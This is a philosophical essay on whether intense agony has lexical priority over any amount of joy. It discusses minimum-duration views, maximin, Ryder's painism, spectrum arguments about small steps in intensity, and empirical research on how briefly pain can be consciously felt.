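Requiring dread or lost hope for agony to gain priority may also exclude some victims. McMahan (2021) imagines "unconnected individuals", who can feel pleasure and pain but have no memory, desires, hopes or fears. On this view, such a being could burn for a day without its agony gaining priority over joy. Many people who give agony priority have reason to resist this conclusion, because they do so partly out of concern for animals, and some animals may have little sense of the future. They could tie priority to physical exhaustion instead, since a being without memory can still become exhausted.

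The boundary may also be vague. Vinding argues that unbearableness comes in degrees, and that we can distinguish wholly bearable from wholly unbearable suffering without a sharp line between them. The same could be true of length, so that a second is clearly too short, a day is clearly long enough, and many lengths in between are unclear. Vagueness helps with the doctor's choice, because it may be unclear whether a 60-second agony has a priority that a 59-second one lacks. But it doesn't help when the lengths are far apart, because a day of agony would still be worse than a trillion separate seconds of it.

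On the minimum-duration view, enough joy can outweigh an isolated picosecond of agony, but not always a picosecond that is part of a longer agony. If every moment of an agony longer than a minute has priority, ending it a picosecond early still outranks any amount of joy, as with the day of torture described earlier. A defender could count only completed minutes, so that most picoseconds make no difference to the total, but preventing the picosecond that completes a minute would still outrank any amount of joy.

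### Mendola and the worst moment

Defenders of a minimum duration still add up agonies that are too short to have priority. Mendola (2009), in *Maximin, Risks, and Flecks*, defends a form of maximin, which doesn't add up suffering at all. It gives priority to improving the condition of the worst off, however much this harms those who would still be better off. Mendola applies it to "flecks of experience", which are parts of single moments, rather than to whole lives. Knutsson quotes Mendola as saying that an earlier version of the principle resembles negative utilitarianism.

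*Intuitive Maximin* (2020) describes a lexical form of maximin, in which ties between the worst off are broken by comparing the second worst off, and so on. Applied to worlds that each contain three equally long moments, it gives this ranking:

| Rank | How good or bad the moments are | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Best | −99, −99, −99 | Its worst moment is the least bad |
| Second | −100, 50, 50 | It ties with the last world on the worst moment, but its second-worst moment is better |
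| Worst | −100, −100, 50 | It has two moments at −100 |

More time in agony makes a world worse, but only as a tiebreaker. A single moment at −100 is worse than any number of moments at −99.

If having no experience counts as zero, lexical maximin ranks the empty world of the opening example above the populated one. It would do so even if the worst moment were a pinprick, so it is no use to people who want agony, but not pinpricks, to outrank joy.

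Lexical maximin gives the ordinary answer about interrupted agony, that a million 59-second agonies are worse than one 60-second agony. The two tie on their worst moment, but the million contain far more moments just as bad. For the same reason, a million five-minute cluster headaches are worse than one equally intense headache that lasts an hour. Mendola admits having doubted that maximin could fit common sense, but argues that it does at the same level of generality. The interrupted cases support this claim, though few people would say that the pinprick case does.

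### Ryder and the greatest sufferer

In *Speciesism and Painism* (2023), the psychologist Richard Ryder adds up pain within individuals but not across them. He calls this theory painism and uses "pain" for every kind of suffering. On his view, the amount of someone's recent pain is approximately its intensity multiplied by its duration. He thinks pains in different individuals have no meaningful total, because nobody experiences their sum. He therefore holds that we should give priority to the "Maximum Sufferer", the individual with the greatest amount of pain, however many others suffer less.

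On this measure, a picosecond of agony counts for almost nothing. An hour-long headache at an intensity of 1 contains 36 trillion times as much pain as a picosecond of agony at an intensity of 100, so the person with the headache would take priority. Ryder thinks later pains count for more than earlier ones, but a modest extra weight would not reverse this.

Other people's joy still can't justify the picosecond of agony, because Ryder holds that one individual's pleasure never justifies another's pain, a rule he calls "arbitrary but axiomatic". It is less clear whether the victim's own joy could justify it. Ryder allows adding up the pains and pleasures that one individual has at the same time, but *Painism Defended* (2015) questions whether pains can be traded against pleasures at all.

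The rule protects the victim of a pinprick as much as the victim of agony. Leuven and Višak (2012), in *Ryder's Painism and His Criticism of Utilitarianism*, imagine a population in which no one is happy or suffering. All but one could have blissful lives if the remaining one endured a brief, mild pain. Ryder's theory rules out this exchange, which is hard to accept whatever one thinks about agony.

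Ryder's refusal to add up pain across people blocks the picosecond argument only when different people suffer the picoseconds. If a trillion people each have a picosecond of agony and an hour of joy, Ryder can think each of them is better off without concluding anything about one person who suffers for a full second. But if one woman suffers all trillion picoseconds, Ryder multiplies her pain by its duration, which makes them as bad as an unbroken second. If her own joy could outweigh each picosecond, enough of it could also outweigh the full second.

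Ryder's verdict on the million 59-second agonies also depends on how many people suffer them. If one woman suffers them all, they are far worse on his measure than a single minute of agony, even with pauses between them. If a million people suffer one each, the person with the 60-second agony is the Maximum Sufferer and has priority over all of them. Leuven and Višak give a more familiar example, in which we can prevent either one broken leg or a million broken arms. If a broken leg is slightly worse than a broken arm, Ryder's theory favours preventing the broken leg.

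Leuven and Višak also reject Ryder's reason for not adding pain across people, which is that nobody feels the total. Utilitarians agree that nobody feels a crowd's combined pain, but they can still judge that an outcome with more pain in it is worse. Ryder's reason also counts against adding up pain within a single life, because nobody feels a year's pain all at once. If a total matters only when someone feels it, multiplying intensity by duration is as mistaken as adding across people, and Mendola's focus on single moments is more consistent. Ryder could reply that one person feels every part of the year's pain, whereas nobody feels every part of a crowd's. But the victim whose memory the torturer erases also feels every part, so this reply commits Ryder to adding up all that victim's bursts of pain.

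## Whether a small change in intensity can matter without limit

A minimum duration creates a sharp cutoff in how long a pain lasts. Every lexical view of agony also has a cutoff in intensity, because agony has to begin somewhere on a scale that runs down to mild discomfort. The claim that joy can't outweigh agony nearly settles how agony ranks against slightly milder pain, even though someone who makes only that claim may hope to avoid ranking the two.

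Suppose that enough joy can outweigh any amount of suffering just below the lexical threshold, even a trillion people enduring it for a trillion years, but that no amount of joy can outweigh a moment of agony. If the milder suffering were at least as bad as the agony, any joy that outweighed it would also outweigh the agony, which contradicts the second assumption. So if we can rank any two amounts of suffering, the moment of agony is worse than a trillion people enduring the milder suffering for a trillion years, although the two kinds of suffering may feel almost the same.

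A defender of lexical priority could say that some amount of the milder suffering is also too much for joy to outweigh. But if the milder suffering adds up evenly over time, then no joy outweighs even a moment of it, by the picosecond argument. The threshold of intensity is then lower than the defender supposed, and the same problem arises for suffering just below the new threshold.

### From torture to a hangnail

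The spectrum argument attacks this ranking in small steps. The philosopher Larry Temkin developed its best-known form from an example by Stuart Rachels. It trades a little intensity for a lot more time:

1. Two years of torture.
2. Twenty years of pain that is just noticeably milder.
3. Two hundred years of pain that is just noticeably milder than that.
4. Two thousand years of pain that is milder again by the same small amount.

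A sequence of pains starts with two years of torture. Each later pain seems worse than the one before it, because it lasts ten times as long and feels almost as bad. If a hundred such steps lead to the ache of a hangnail, the sequence ends with 2 × 10¹⁰⁰ years of that ache. If every step makes things worse, those years of aching are worse than the two years of torture.

Most people find this hard to believe. To avoid it, they have to reject at least one of three claims: that a finite number of small steps leads from torture to a hangnail, that enough extra time always makes up for a small drop in intensity, or that "worse than" is transitive. Temkin thinks the argument gives strong reason to doubt transitivity, but he doesn't reject it.

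Bentham's Bulldog makes the argument by increasing the number of people in pain instead of how long the pain lasts. Boiling 100 people in water at 199.99 degrees would be worse than boiling one person at 200 degrees, and boiling 10,000 people at 199.98 degrees would be worse still. If the water is merely uncomfortable once it is 90 degrees cooler, the sequence reaches that temperature after 9,000 steps, with 10¹⁸⁰⁰⁰ people in the water. Besides transitivity, the argument requires only a principle that Bentham's Bulldog calls Replacement: making suffering slightly less intense while inflicting it on 100,000 times as many people makes things worse.

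Bentham's Bulldog also defends transitivity. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A would pay a penny for each of three trades and end up with what they started with, three cents poorer. Such preferences also rank combinations inconsistently. A and B together should be better than B and C together, since A beats B and B beats C. But B is in both pairs and C beats A, so the second pair should be better than the first.

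When a principle conflicts with a judgement about a single case, Bentham's Bulldog would usually give up the judgement. If our judgements are right 90 percent of the time, a true principle that covers a hundred cases will seem wrong in about ten of them, so one apparent counterexample proves little. That is fair, but a false principle can also look true. Replacement could hold at 8,999 of the 9,000 steps and fail at one, and someone who checked a few dozen steps would probably miss the failure.

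### Pummer's charge of hypersensitivity

The philosopher Theron Pummer argues that we cannot defend the judgement about torture by giving up transitivity. Pummer compares every pain in the sequence with the same two years of torture, so the argument does not rely on transitivity to link one comparison to the next.

Three years of torture are worse than two. If enough extra time can make up for a slight drop in intensity when we compare two pains directly, it should also do so when we compare each of them with two years of torture. Some length of a slightly milder pain would then also be worse than two years of torture. Repeating this step for milder and milder pains leads to the conclusion that some length of the hangnail's pain would be worse than two years of torture.

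Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to say that, at some intensity, a long enough pain is worse than two years of torture, while no length of a just noticeably milder pain is. Pummer calls this hypersensitivity to intensity. Capping how much worse extra time can make a pain would be an alternative, but Pummer finds such a cap very implausible, and time-linear aggregation rules it out. People who combine time-linear aggregation with lexical priority therefore have to answer the hypersensitivity objection.

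### What has to happen between neighbouring pains

Suppose that we can rank all amounts of all the pains in a sequence like this, that the ranking is transitive, and that some amount of torture is worse than any amount of hangnail pain. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz, whose theorem Vinding used to explain minimum durations, showed that some amount of one pain in the sequence must then be worse than any amount of the next.

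To see why, suppose this never happened. Then for any amount of torture, some amount of the next pain would be at least as bad, some amount of the pain after that would be at least as bad again, and so on down to the hangnail. Enough hangnail pain would therefore be at least as bad as any given amount of torture, which contradicts the starting assumption.

But the break can be weak, meaning it takes several instances of the worse pain to outrank any amount of the milder one. In Vinding's earlier example, three seconds of torture outrank any amount of toe-stubbing, but one second does not.

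The example is less reassuring when the two pains are close in intensity. Suppose that three seconds of pain at intensity 9 are worse than any number of seconds at 8.99, however many people suffer them, but that one second at 9 is not. A difference of a hundredth of a point still matters without limit once the pain lasts three seconds, so Pummer's charge applies to weak breaks too.

If pains add up independently of one another, a weak break implies a strong one. Nebel sets out a proof of this in *Totalism Without Repugnance*, using the same steps that took Mogensen from ten billion tortured lives to one. If one second of pain at intensity 9 is no worse than a million seconds at 8.99, then three seconds at 9 are no worse than three million seconds at 8.99, so they can't be worse than every number of seconds at 8.99. Vinding's reply is therefore available to people who think agony must last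 a while to gain priority, but not to people who add up every second of it evenly.

Vinding's other suggestion is that several torments at once could outrank any amount of mild pain, even if none of them could alone. On this view, the steps between torture and mild pain are not all small, since adding despair to a terrible headache, for example, is not a small step.

### Small steps in heat and small steps in pain

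The philosopher Justin Klocksiem, whom Vinding cites, is associated with the view that there can be a sharp step between bearable and unbearable suffering. If that step is also a large change in how the suffering feels, the sequence looks gradual only because we describe it in degrees of heat. Nobody then has to claim that a small difference matters without limit, so Pummer's charge doesn't apply.

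Vinding similarly objects to arguments that use temperature. In one such sequence, someone burns at 500 degrees for a day, at 490 degrees for ten days, at 480 degrees for a hundred days, and so on, down to 50 degrees for 10⁴⁵ days. A defender of lexical priority can agree that the last item is worse than the first day, because the last item also contains a great deal of agony. A temperature of 50 degrees causes only discomfort in the first few minutes, but someone who stays at it for long enough will eventually suffer far more.

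This answers the sequences in which one person burns for longer and longer, but not the one by Bentham's Bulldog, in which the number of people grows and each can spend the same short time in the water. To answer that sequence, a defender of lexical priority has to show that the feeling itself changes abruptly somewhere between 200 degrees and a hot bath.

Elif, the commenter who divides pain into five levels, thinks a small change in intensity can matter without limit. Touch and pain travel along different nerve fibres, and Elif argues that the brain sorts signals into a few levels of urgency because a separate feeling for every fraction of a degree would have had no evolutionary benefit. Another commenter asked what could change so much between a thousandth of a degree below a boundary and a thousandth above it. Elif compared the boundary to the load limit of a bridge, where one extra ton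 can make the bridge collapse.

The comparison makes sense, since a small cause can have a large effect. But whether pain works this way is an empirical question, and the evidence from heat counts somewhat against it. Bruce Tsai, who raised the problem of the five-minute cluster headaches, points out that people can stand water at 35 degrees for a very long time but quickly stop tolerating it above 40. Tsai explains this apparent jump by the receptors that detect painful heat, which start to respond at around that temperature. As the water gets hotter, more of them fire, and they fire more often. We could gradually reduce the number of receptors, their rate of firing and the time of exposure to zero, and Tsai sees no point at which the suffering would have to change in kind.

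A jump could also be large but finite. The commenter who questioned Elif noted that ice and liquid water have different properties, but we can still compare their masses. A sudden change in how pain feels might make it a thousand times worse, but enough of the milder pain could still be equally bad.

Threshold views need the jump to come between terrible pain and slightly more terrible pain, where a change in kind is harder to find. If there is an obvious change in kind anywhere, it is where discomfort turns into pain. But a lexical threshold there would mean that no amount of joy could outweigh a stubbed toe, which is the sort of verdict these views were supposed to avoid.

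### Steps that are almost true

Perhaps there is no single step where priority begins. The spectrum argument resembles the sorites paradox, in which losing one hair never seems to make a person bald, although losing all of them does. Pummer describes a version in which two things vary at once, as they do with pain. It starts with a full head of hair, and each step confines the hair to a slightly smaller area while adding many more hairs. If no step can make the head bald, then a head with only one immensely dense ponytail is not bald either.

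Simon Knutsson has applied many-valued logic, in which statements can be partly true, to sequence arguments. This could help with a sequence that runs in a thousand steps from torture to a hangnail. The claim that enough of the pain at a given step would be worse than two years of torture is completely true for torture itself, so it has a value of 1. The value falls by 0.001 with each step, reaching 0 for the hangnail.

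The argument needs a thousand premises of the form "if enough of this pain would be worse, then enough of the next would be". In one common many-valued logic, such a premise falls short of complete truth by the amount that truth drops from its "if" clause to its "then" clause. Every premise is then 0.999 true, but the conclusion is completely false because the thousand small shortfalls add up. No barely noticeable difference turns a complete truth into a complete falsehood, so Pummer's charge doesn't clearly apply to any step. This fits Vinding's view that unbearableness comes in degrees.

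Bentham's Bulldog objects that it can't be vague whether something is infinitely bad. Nebel replies that ordinary morality often gives great weight to vague conditions. For example, it can be unclear whether someone consented freely or knew what they were doing, even though a great deal depends on the answer.

Nebel also argues that people who add up well-being on a single scale have the same problem. The example is a sequence of lives, from excellent to horrible, in which each life contains one nanosecond less of mild pleasure than the one before. At some point, a life that is worth living comes just before one that isn't. On this view, any number of lives of the first kind is better than any number of the second, although the two kinds differ by only a nanosecond of mild pleasure.

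The two cases are less alike than Nebel suggests. On a single scale, the person whose life drops below the line loses only a nanosecond of mild pleasure, which an equally small gain would make up for, but on a lexical view, no amount of joy can make up for pain that rises above the line. Many-valued logic makes the location of that line vague, but crossing it matters just as much. A person deciding whether to accept some pain in return for joy also still needs to know what to do when it is only half true that no joy could outweigh the pain.

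### Pains that can't be ranked

The proof about neighbouring pains assumed that we can rank any two amounts of them. Nebel gives up that assumption and keeps transitivity. Some things may be impossible to rank. For example, neither of the Beatles albums *Revolver* and *Rubber Soul* seems better than the other. If they were equal, adding one great song to *Revolver* would make it better than *Rubber Soul*. Many people doubt that it would, which suggests that we can't rank the albums, even as equals.

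Nebel thinks large amounts of trivial harm can stand in the same relation to a small amount of agony. Suppose we can either spare a prisoner a few hours of torture or relieve the minor headaches of a vast number of people. Nebel suggests that either choice is permissible. But if we could spare the prisoner a year of torture, it would be wrong to relieve the headaches instead, however many there were.

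Nebel's rule has two thresholds, one for important things and one for trivial things. For agony and headaches, they might be 60 seconds of agony and 1,000 headaches. If one world has over 60 seconds less agony than another, it is better, however many headaches it contains. If it has only 30 seconds less, it is better if it has fewer than 500 extra headaches. With 500 or more, neither world is at least as good as the other.

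This gives a new answer to the picosecond case. If we replace the headaches with joy and set the second threshold at a thousand years of joy, a world with a picosecond of agony and less than about half a millisecond of joy is worse than an empty world. With more joy than that, neither world is at least as good as the other. No amount of joy outweighs the picosecond, since that would require the populated world to be at least as good as the empty one. But the empty world isn't better either, so someone who cared only about outcomes could permissibly choose the ten billion delightful lives.

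Together, these choices can produce a bad outcome. Adding another picosecond of agony along with a year of joy never makes a world worse than it was. After 61 trillion additions, though, the world contains 61 seconds of agony and is worse than an empty one. Nebel compares such sequences to the philosopher Warren Quinn's case of a man who receives $10,000 each time he turns up his own pain by a negligible amount. Each increase may be reasonable even though the whole series isn't.

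If some of the amounts in between are incomparable, torture can also be worse than any amount of hangnail pain without any pain in the sequence being worse than every amount of the next. The rule with two thresholds doesn't achieve this by itself, because 61 seconds of the mildest agony are still worse than any amount of the pain just below it. Nebel therefore adds that it is vague where the important things begin.

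Even then, Nebel accepts that at some point in the sequence, no amount of the milder item outranks even a little of its neighbour. For pain, this means that no amount of a barely milder pain is worse than a moment of the more intense one. Pummer considers a reply of this kind and finds it only slightly less implausible than an ordinary break. The improvement is worth having, because "not worse" permits trades that "better" would forbid. But a small difference in intensity still prevents any amount of extra suffering from making the milder pain worse.

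### Bergman's asymptote

Bergman tries to make the threshold less abrupt by changing what happens just below it. The idea is to measure suffering by something that rises with it, such as the activity of pain neurons, and to ask how much joy would make up for each level. As the level approaches the threshold, the joy required rises without limit. The threshold is then an asymptote, a line that the curve approaches but never reaches.

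Suppose the threshold is 9, and a second of pain at intensity *i* requires 1/(9 − *i*) hours of joy to outweigh it. A second at 8 requires an hour, a second at 8.9 requires ten hours, and a second at 8.999999 requires a million hours, or about 114 years. At 9, no amount is enough. Bergman thinks the radical part of the view comes before the threshold, where the number of happy lives needed to outweigh some suffering is already too large for anyone to write down, and that the step from there to infinity seems small.

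A reader pointed out that the joy required to outweigh a pain can rise without limit and never become infinite. If it were the square of the pain's intensity, some finite amount of joy would outweigh each pain, though no single amount would outweigh them all. Bergman accepted the correction. The asymptote is therefore an extra assumption, and Tsai objected that Bergman had given little reason to make it. Bergman finds it the most natural way to reconcile the conviction that happiness can make up for a paper cut with the conviction that an ideal egoist would refuse seventy years of torture, however much bliss they got in return. The asymptote does reconcile the two, but it can't also serve as evidence for the second.

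The curve also spreads hypersensitivity over a wider range. The same reader imagined cluster headaches on a scale where each level is ten times as bad as the one below. If it takes an enormous enough amount of joy to outweigh the worst headaches, the scale has more than ten billion levels. It would then be better for everyone on Earth to have a headache at level 10,000,000,000 than for one person to have one at level 10,000,000,010, although the two headaches might feel nearly the same.

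High finite rates don't have to produce such results. Elliott Thornley's suggestion that a second of cluster headache might require trillions upon trillions of years of bliss to outweigh it is modest by comparison. A trillion trillion years is about 3 × 10³¹ seconds. If each step up in intensity multiplies the bliss required by ten, it takes about 32 steps to get from a second of pain that one second of bliss outweighs to one that requires all those years. Each step could be an increase in intensity that anyone would notice.

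The original problem remains at the threshold despite the asymptote. A century or so of joy outweighs a second at 8.999999, but no amount outweighs a second at 9. Thornley based an objection on such pairs, comparing two worlds. The first contains suffering that joy can only just outweigh, and a population happy enough to outweigh it. The second contains slightly worse suffering that no joy can outweigh, and a population that is *n* times better off. Bergman has to prefer the first world, however large *n* is. Thornley adds that the improvement could consist of longer lives for vast numbers of people who would otherwise die young, or of relief for vast numbers in severe pain below the threshold. In another version of the objection, the second world contains only a small risk of the slightly worse suffering.

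Another commenter replied that infinitely many levels of suffering lie between the two, so the second is not just a little worse than the first. Thornley answered that infinitely many numbers also lie between 1,000,000 and 1,000,001, yet the second is only slightly larger. If levels of suffering seem too abstract, the two worlds can differ in the temperature of a fire instead.

Tsai asked Bergman to compare two futures:

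- Seventy years of suffering above the threshold, followed by a trillion happy human lives and a trillion happy pig lives.
- The same suffering shortened by one hour, followed by a trillion human lives and a trillion pig lives spent in suffering just below the threshold.

Under lexical priority, the second future is better because it contains an hour less of the worst suffering. Tsai doubted that anyone who rejects the outweighing view because its trades are hard to accept should find this trade easier to accept.

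Bergman called these the most important objections to the view and at first gave three replies. The first was to be more confident about refusing to trade agony for joy than about any trade between two kinds of suffering. This is hard to sustain because, as the derivation at the start of this section shows, the refusal leads in a few steps to a verdict about the milder suffering. The second was to trust whatever the ideal egoist would choose, even if that was the first future. This would conflict with lexical priority unless the egoist could also resist the derivation. The third was that suffering just below the threshold might feel completely different from suffering just above it.

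After more thought, Bergman moved away from the first two replies and much closer to thinking that the central claim, that some suffering cannot be outweighed by any joy, is wrong. Bergman still hoped that the last reply might work, but granted that the claim is more or less disproved if a very small change near the threshold makes only a very small difference to how the suffering feels.

Bergman was reluctant to go further because it seemed strange that an egoist who refuses seventy years of torture must also give up divine bliss for a tiny reduction in suffering. Nebel's rule would partly avoid this. With a duration threshold of 60 seconds, easing a 30-second agony to just below the lexical threshold would not be better than keeping the bliss. But if the agony lasted an hour, the same slight easing would still outweigh any bliss.

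## Whether agony can last a picosecond, and which clock measures it

Bergman still hoped that suffering just above the intensity threshold might feel completely different from suffering just below it. One might similarly hope that agony can't last as little as a picosecond, because then nobody would have to say how much joy would outweigh a picosecond of it.

Picoseconds of agony are common in one sense, since an hour of torture contains 3.6 × 10¹⁵ of them, but each is part of a longer agony. The victim in the opening example has a picosecond of agony with no pain before or after it, and the picosecond argument likewise compares a full second with a trillion separate picoseconds. The fact that a long agony has picosecond-long parts doesn't show that one of them could occur alone and still be agony, just as nobody can play a single picosecond of a melody on its own.

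### A hand on a frying pan

Bergman's frying pan example gives the simplest reason to doubt that agony can last a picosecond. If someone keeps a hand on the pan for an hour, their brain is already in agony during a nanosecond from the middle of that hour, but in the first nanosecond of contact it hasn't changed at all. A picosecond is a thousand times shorter than a nanosecond. In that time the pan would hardly begin to warm the skin, and a nerve signal travelling at ten metres a second would cover about a tenth of the width of an atom. Vinding describes a similar case, a split-second burn.

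These examples show that a very brief contact may cause no agony, but they don't rule out a very brief agony, because the length of a stimulus is a poor guide to the length of the pain. The stimulus can be much shorter than the pain, for instance. Bastuji, Frot and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of sensory and limbic noxious input into the anterior insula*, fired painful laser pulses lasting 5 milliseconds (thousandths of a second) at ten epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. An area that registers the strength and place of a pain responded at the same time as the amygdala, which contributes to pain's emotional side. A third area, the anterior insula, responded about 30 milliseconds later, but its activity became coordinated with the amygdala's only after 700 milliseconds, long after the pulse had ended.

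To isolate a single picosecond, suppose a brain appears from nowhere in exactly the state of someone half an hour into torture, and vanishes a picosecond later. The brain suffers if being in that state is enough for agony, but if agony is a process that takes longer than a picosecond, the brain vanishes before it can feel anything.

### How long a pain takes to become conscious

Pain takes a fraction of a second to arrive. *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Posterior Insula in Chronic Pain* reports that the brain's outer layer first responds 180 to 230 milliseconds after a painful laser pulse. *Cortical responses to salient nociceptive and not nociceptive stimuli* reports that the largest part of the response to a pulse on the hand peaks after 200 to 350 milliseconds.

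Castellote and Valls-Solé (2019), in *Temporal relationship between perceptual and physiological events triggered by nociceptive heat stimuli*, tried to find out when people become aware of painful heat. A probe on the skin of 15 volunteers heated from 32 to 52 degrees in 286 milliseconds, causing pain they rated 8.8 out of 10. The volunteers watched a fast-moving clock and reported its position when they felt the heat. On average, they placed the feeling 342 milliseconds after the heating began. With weaker heat, which they rated about 5, the figure was close to 390 milliseconds. When asked to react as fast as they could to the strongest heat, they took 464 milliseconds.

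The reported times may not be exact. The main brain response to the strongest heat peaked at 478 milliseconds, well after the volunteers said they had felt it, and the brain has to work out the clock position it remembers. But even a perfect measurement of the delay between the heat and the feeling would not give the length of the shortest pain, because a brief pain could follow a long delay.

### The shortest conscious moment

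Most research on the shortest conscious episode concerns vision, and the estimates vary widely. An old hypothesis divided visual experience into moments of about 100 milliseconds and predicted that two stimuli less than 100 milliseconds apart would merge. *The effect of object perception on event integration and segregation* explains that when researchers kept the interval between the two onsets fixed and showed the first stimulus for longer, the stimuli merged less, which the hypothesis can't easily explain. *Temporal Integration Windows for Naturalistic Visual Sequences* lists windows of 100 to 150 milliseconds for some visual tasks and about 300 for others, along with a "subjective present" of two to three seconds, the stretch that people experience as now.

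Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*, found still longer windows for small sideways shifts in a stream of lines. Viewers could not report shifts separately when they fell within the same window, which lasted up to 450 milliseconds. Mogensen describes a later experiment with shifts at 0, 330 and 490 milliseconds. The first two cancelled each other out, but the third stayed separate, even though it came only 160 milliseconds after the second. This suggests that the brain updates what people see in separate steps rather than by continuously blending recent input.

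A theory that explains such results also makes it harder to say how long an experience lasts. In *Time Slices*, Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski (2016) propose that the brain analyses a stimulus unconsciously for up to 400 milliseconds and then makes all its features, including its duration, conscious at once. On this account, a green line that appears for 50 milliseconds is labelled "50 milliseconds" just as it is labelled "green", and nobody experiences it *for* 50 milliseconds. In an illusion of touch that fits the theory, rapid taps at the wrist and then near the elbow feel like a rabbit hopping up the arm, although the brain can't know where to put the hops in between until the taps reach the elbow.

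If this theory is right, the smallest time difference people can detect is not the length of their shortest experience. People can distinguish two clicks 1 to 3 milliseconds apart, but they see two disks shown about 40 milliseconds apart as simultaneous. Herzog and colleagues think both kinds of finding measure unconscious analysis, and they say no experiment can directly measure how long the resulting conscious experience lasts. It may last until the next one replaces it, like the display on a digital watch, or it may last only a moment, with no experience until the next.

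They suggest that the 400 milliseconds of processing set a lower limit on the length of a conscious experience in their experiment. That follows if each experience lasts until the next is ready, but not if experiences are brief flashes. If they are flashes, ordinary agony might consist of very short episodes with unconscious gaps between them, and the experiments would not rule out episodes of a picosecond. Mogensen thinks the evidence supports sudden changes in what people experience but not gaps in experience itself. The measurements are therefore compatible with a minimum length for agony of 400 milliseconds or much less.

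### Experiences that last and experiences that don't

Philosophers disagree about whether an experience has to last as long as what it presents. People seem to see a ball move, rather than see it in one place after another and infer the movement. Many philosophers explain this by saying a person is aware of a short interval all at once. They call this interval the specious present, and Mogensen notes that estimates of its length are typically under a second.

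According to retentionalism, an experience can be almost instantaneous and still present a whole interval, just as a single sentence can describe a long war. A picosecond of experience could then present half a second of burning. The brain that appeared from nowhere would feel as if it had been burning for the past half second, and the isolated picosecond of agony would be possible, at least in principle.

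Other philosophers think that experience itself extends through time. On a strong version of this view, which Mogensen finds in Ian Phillips's work, an experience must have any temporal property it represents, so an experience of half a second of burning takes half a second. Someone who holds this view can add that a much shorter slice is conscious only as part of the whole, so the vanishing brain feels nothing. Herzog and colleagues describe the dispute as unresolved. Their own theory is closer to retentionalism, because it allows a percept to carry a duration label of 50 milliseconds without lasting that long.

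Anyone who rejects the picosecond case as impossible therefore needs a particular theory of consciousness. The frying pan alone doesn't supply one.

### Twenty moments in a second

Suppose such a theory is right, and the shortest possible agony lasts 50 milliseconds. The picosecond argument still applies, with the second divided into twenty separate moments instead of a trillion. Anyone who thinks no joy can outweigh a full second of agony must then say the same about 50 milliseconds of it.

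| Shortest possible agony | How many fit in a second | How many fit in a minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 picosecond | 1 trillion | 60 trillion |
| 50 milliseconds | 20 | 1,200 |
| 100 milliseconds | 10 | 600 |
| 450 milliseconds | 2 | 133 |
| 3 seconds | None | 20 |

In one respect the argument is stronger with twenty moments than with a trillion, because people who distrust their judgement about enormous numbers have little reason to distrust it about twenty. To reject the argument, they have to say that one second of agony is worse than any number of separate agonies a twentieth as long, which is a bold claim about two durations that people could experience.

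The conclusion is only a little easier to accept than the original. Most people who think a long, happy life makes up for a picosecond of agony would presumably say the same about 50 milliseconds, which is shorter than a blink.

Three seconds of the worst pain is long enough to dread, and a defender of lexical priority might be content to say that no joy outweighs it. But the evidence for a three-second unit of experience concerns how much people experience as "now", not how briefly they can feel something. A person can notice a pinprick that begins and ends well within three seconds.

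The minimum would also have to apply to every creature that can suffer. Mogensen collects evidence that some animals perceive much faster than people do. A flickering light looks steady to people at about 60 flashes a second, but a small bird called the pied flycatcher still sees the flicker at more than twice that rate. Assassin flies can process an image and prepare to act on it in 6 to 9 milliseconds, while human light receptors take 30 to 60 milliseconds just to start signalling the brain. A minimum based on human vision may therefore not hold for agony in general, although this evidence doesn't show that flies feel pain or that animals with faster vision have shorter pains.

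A shortest moment of pain does help with the earlier case, in which stopping a day of torture a picosecond early outranked any amount of joy. Suppose pain comes in whole frames of 50 milliseconds, and only the number of frames matters. A frame contains 50 billion picoseconds, so stopping the torture a picosecond early will almost never change the number of frames. When it does, it spares the victim a full 50 milliseconds of agony. But if a frame can end early, the last picosecond still counts.

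### Clock time and felt time

So far duration has meant time on a clock, which may be the wrong measure. Vacchablogga's *Experiencing time, and pain* (2020) compares a pain that lasts five minutes with the same pain lasting ten minutes while time seems to pass twice as fast. The ten-minute pain is worse if clock time matters, but the two may be equally bad if felt time matters instead.

Time-linear aggregation is compatible with either measure. Bergman prefers felt time, which is appealing since a pain is bad for people because of how it feels to them. Felt time could also explain why suffering seems to count for more than happiness. Mogensen cites evidence that time seems to pass slowly for people in pain and quickly when they feel good. An hour of suffering might therefore contain more felt time than an hour of equally intense happiness. This could justify giving suffering some extra weight,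 but it wouldn't justify lexical priority unless time in agony slowed down without limit.

Many people find the case of Simone even more persuasive. Tiny probes record everything that happens in Simone's nervous system from birth to death. A computer then reproduces all of it several times at different speeds. One run takes less than an hour and another takes decades. Assume that each run creates a person who has exactly Simone's experiences. None of these people could tell from the inside how fast their run was, so it is natural to think that their pains are equally bad, which would make clock time irrelevant.

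Mogensen's *Welfare and felt duration* argues against this conclusion. Felt time has to be more than a belief about time, because someone who is in pain for six minutes but believes it lasted five is no better off for the mistake. Mogensen defines clock time as the time on an ideal clock that travels with the sufferer, so that relativity doesn't make a pain's length depend on who measures it. The challenge is to say what felt time is and why more of it should make a pain worse.

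A student whose steering failed at 60 miles an hour said that the car seemed to take five minutes to stop, though it took a few seconds. Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips propose that people in emergencies think much faster than usual, which makes the world seem slow by comparison. Mogensen finds this plausible but sees no reason why a pain should be worse just because the sufferer has more thoughts during it. Those thoughts might include terror, which would make the pain more intense, but the pain would then be worse because of its intensity, not because it seemed to last longer.

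Carla Merino-Rajme's theory measures felt time by the number of frames in an experience, each of which counts as one unit. If the frames come twice as fast, a minute feels twice as long. Mogensen disputes the seemingly obvious inference that a pain with more frames is worse because frames are what the pain is made of. Mogensen's objection is that a mind could have continuous experience, with no frames. If we count its unbroken pain as a single frame, eight hours of pain is no worse than one second. The comparison makes no more sense if we say that the pain has infinitely many frames, or that there is no number of them.

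One reason extra frames might still matter is that a mind with faster frames may feel peaks of pain that a slower one averages out. Suppose a pain alternates evenly between intensities of 2 and 8, and that badness is the square of intensity. A mind that feels only the average, 5, has a badness of 25 per second, but one that feels each intensity separately has an average badness of 34 per second. On a lexical view, the difference could be unlimited. If agony starts at 9, a pain that alternates between 8 and 9.5 contains agony for the faster mind but averages a bearable 8.75 for the slower one. But it is only a guess that minds average pain in this way, and the explanation doesn't apply to steady pain, which has no peaks.

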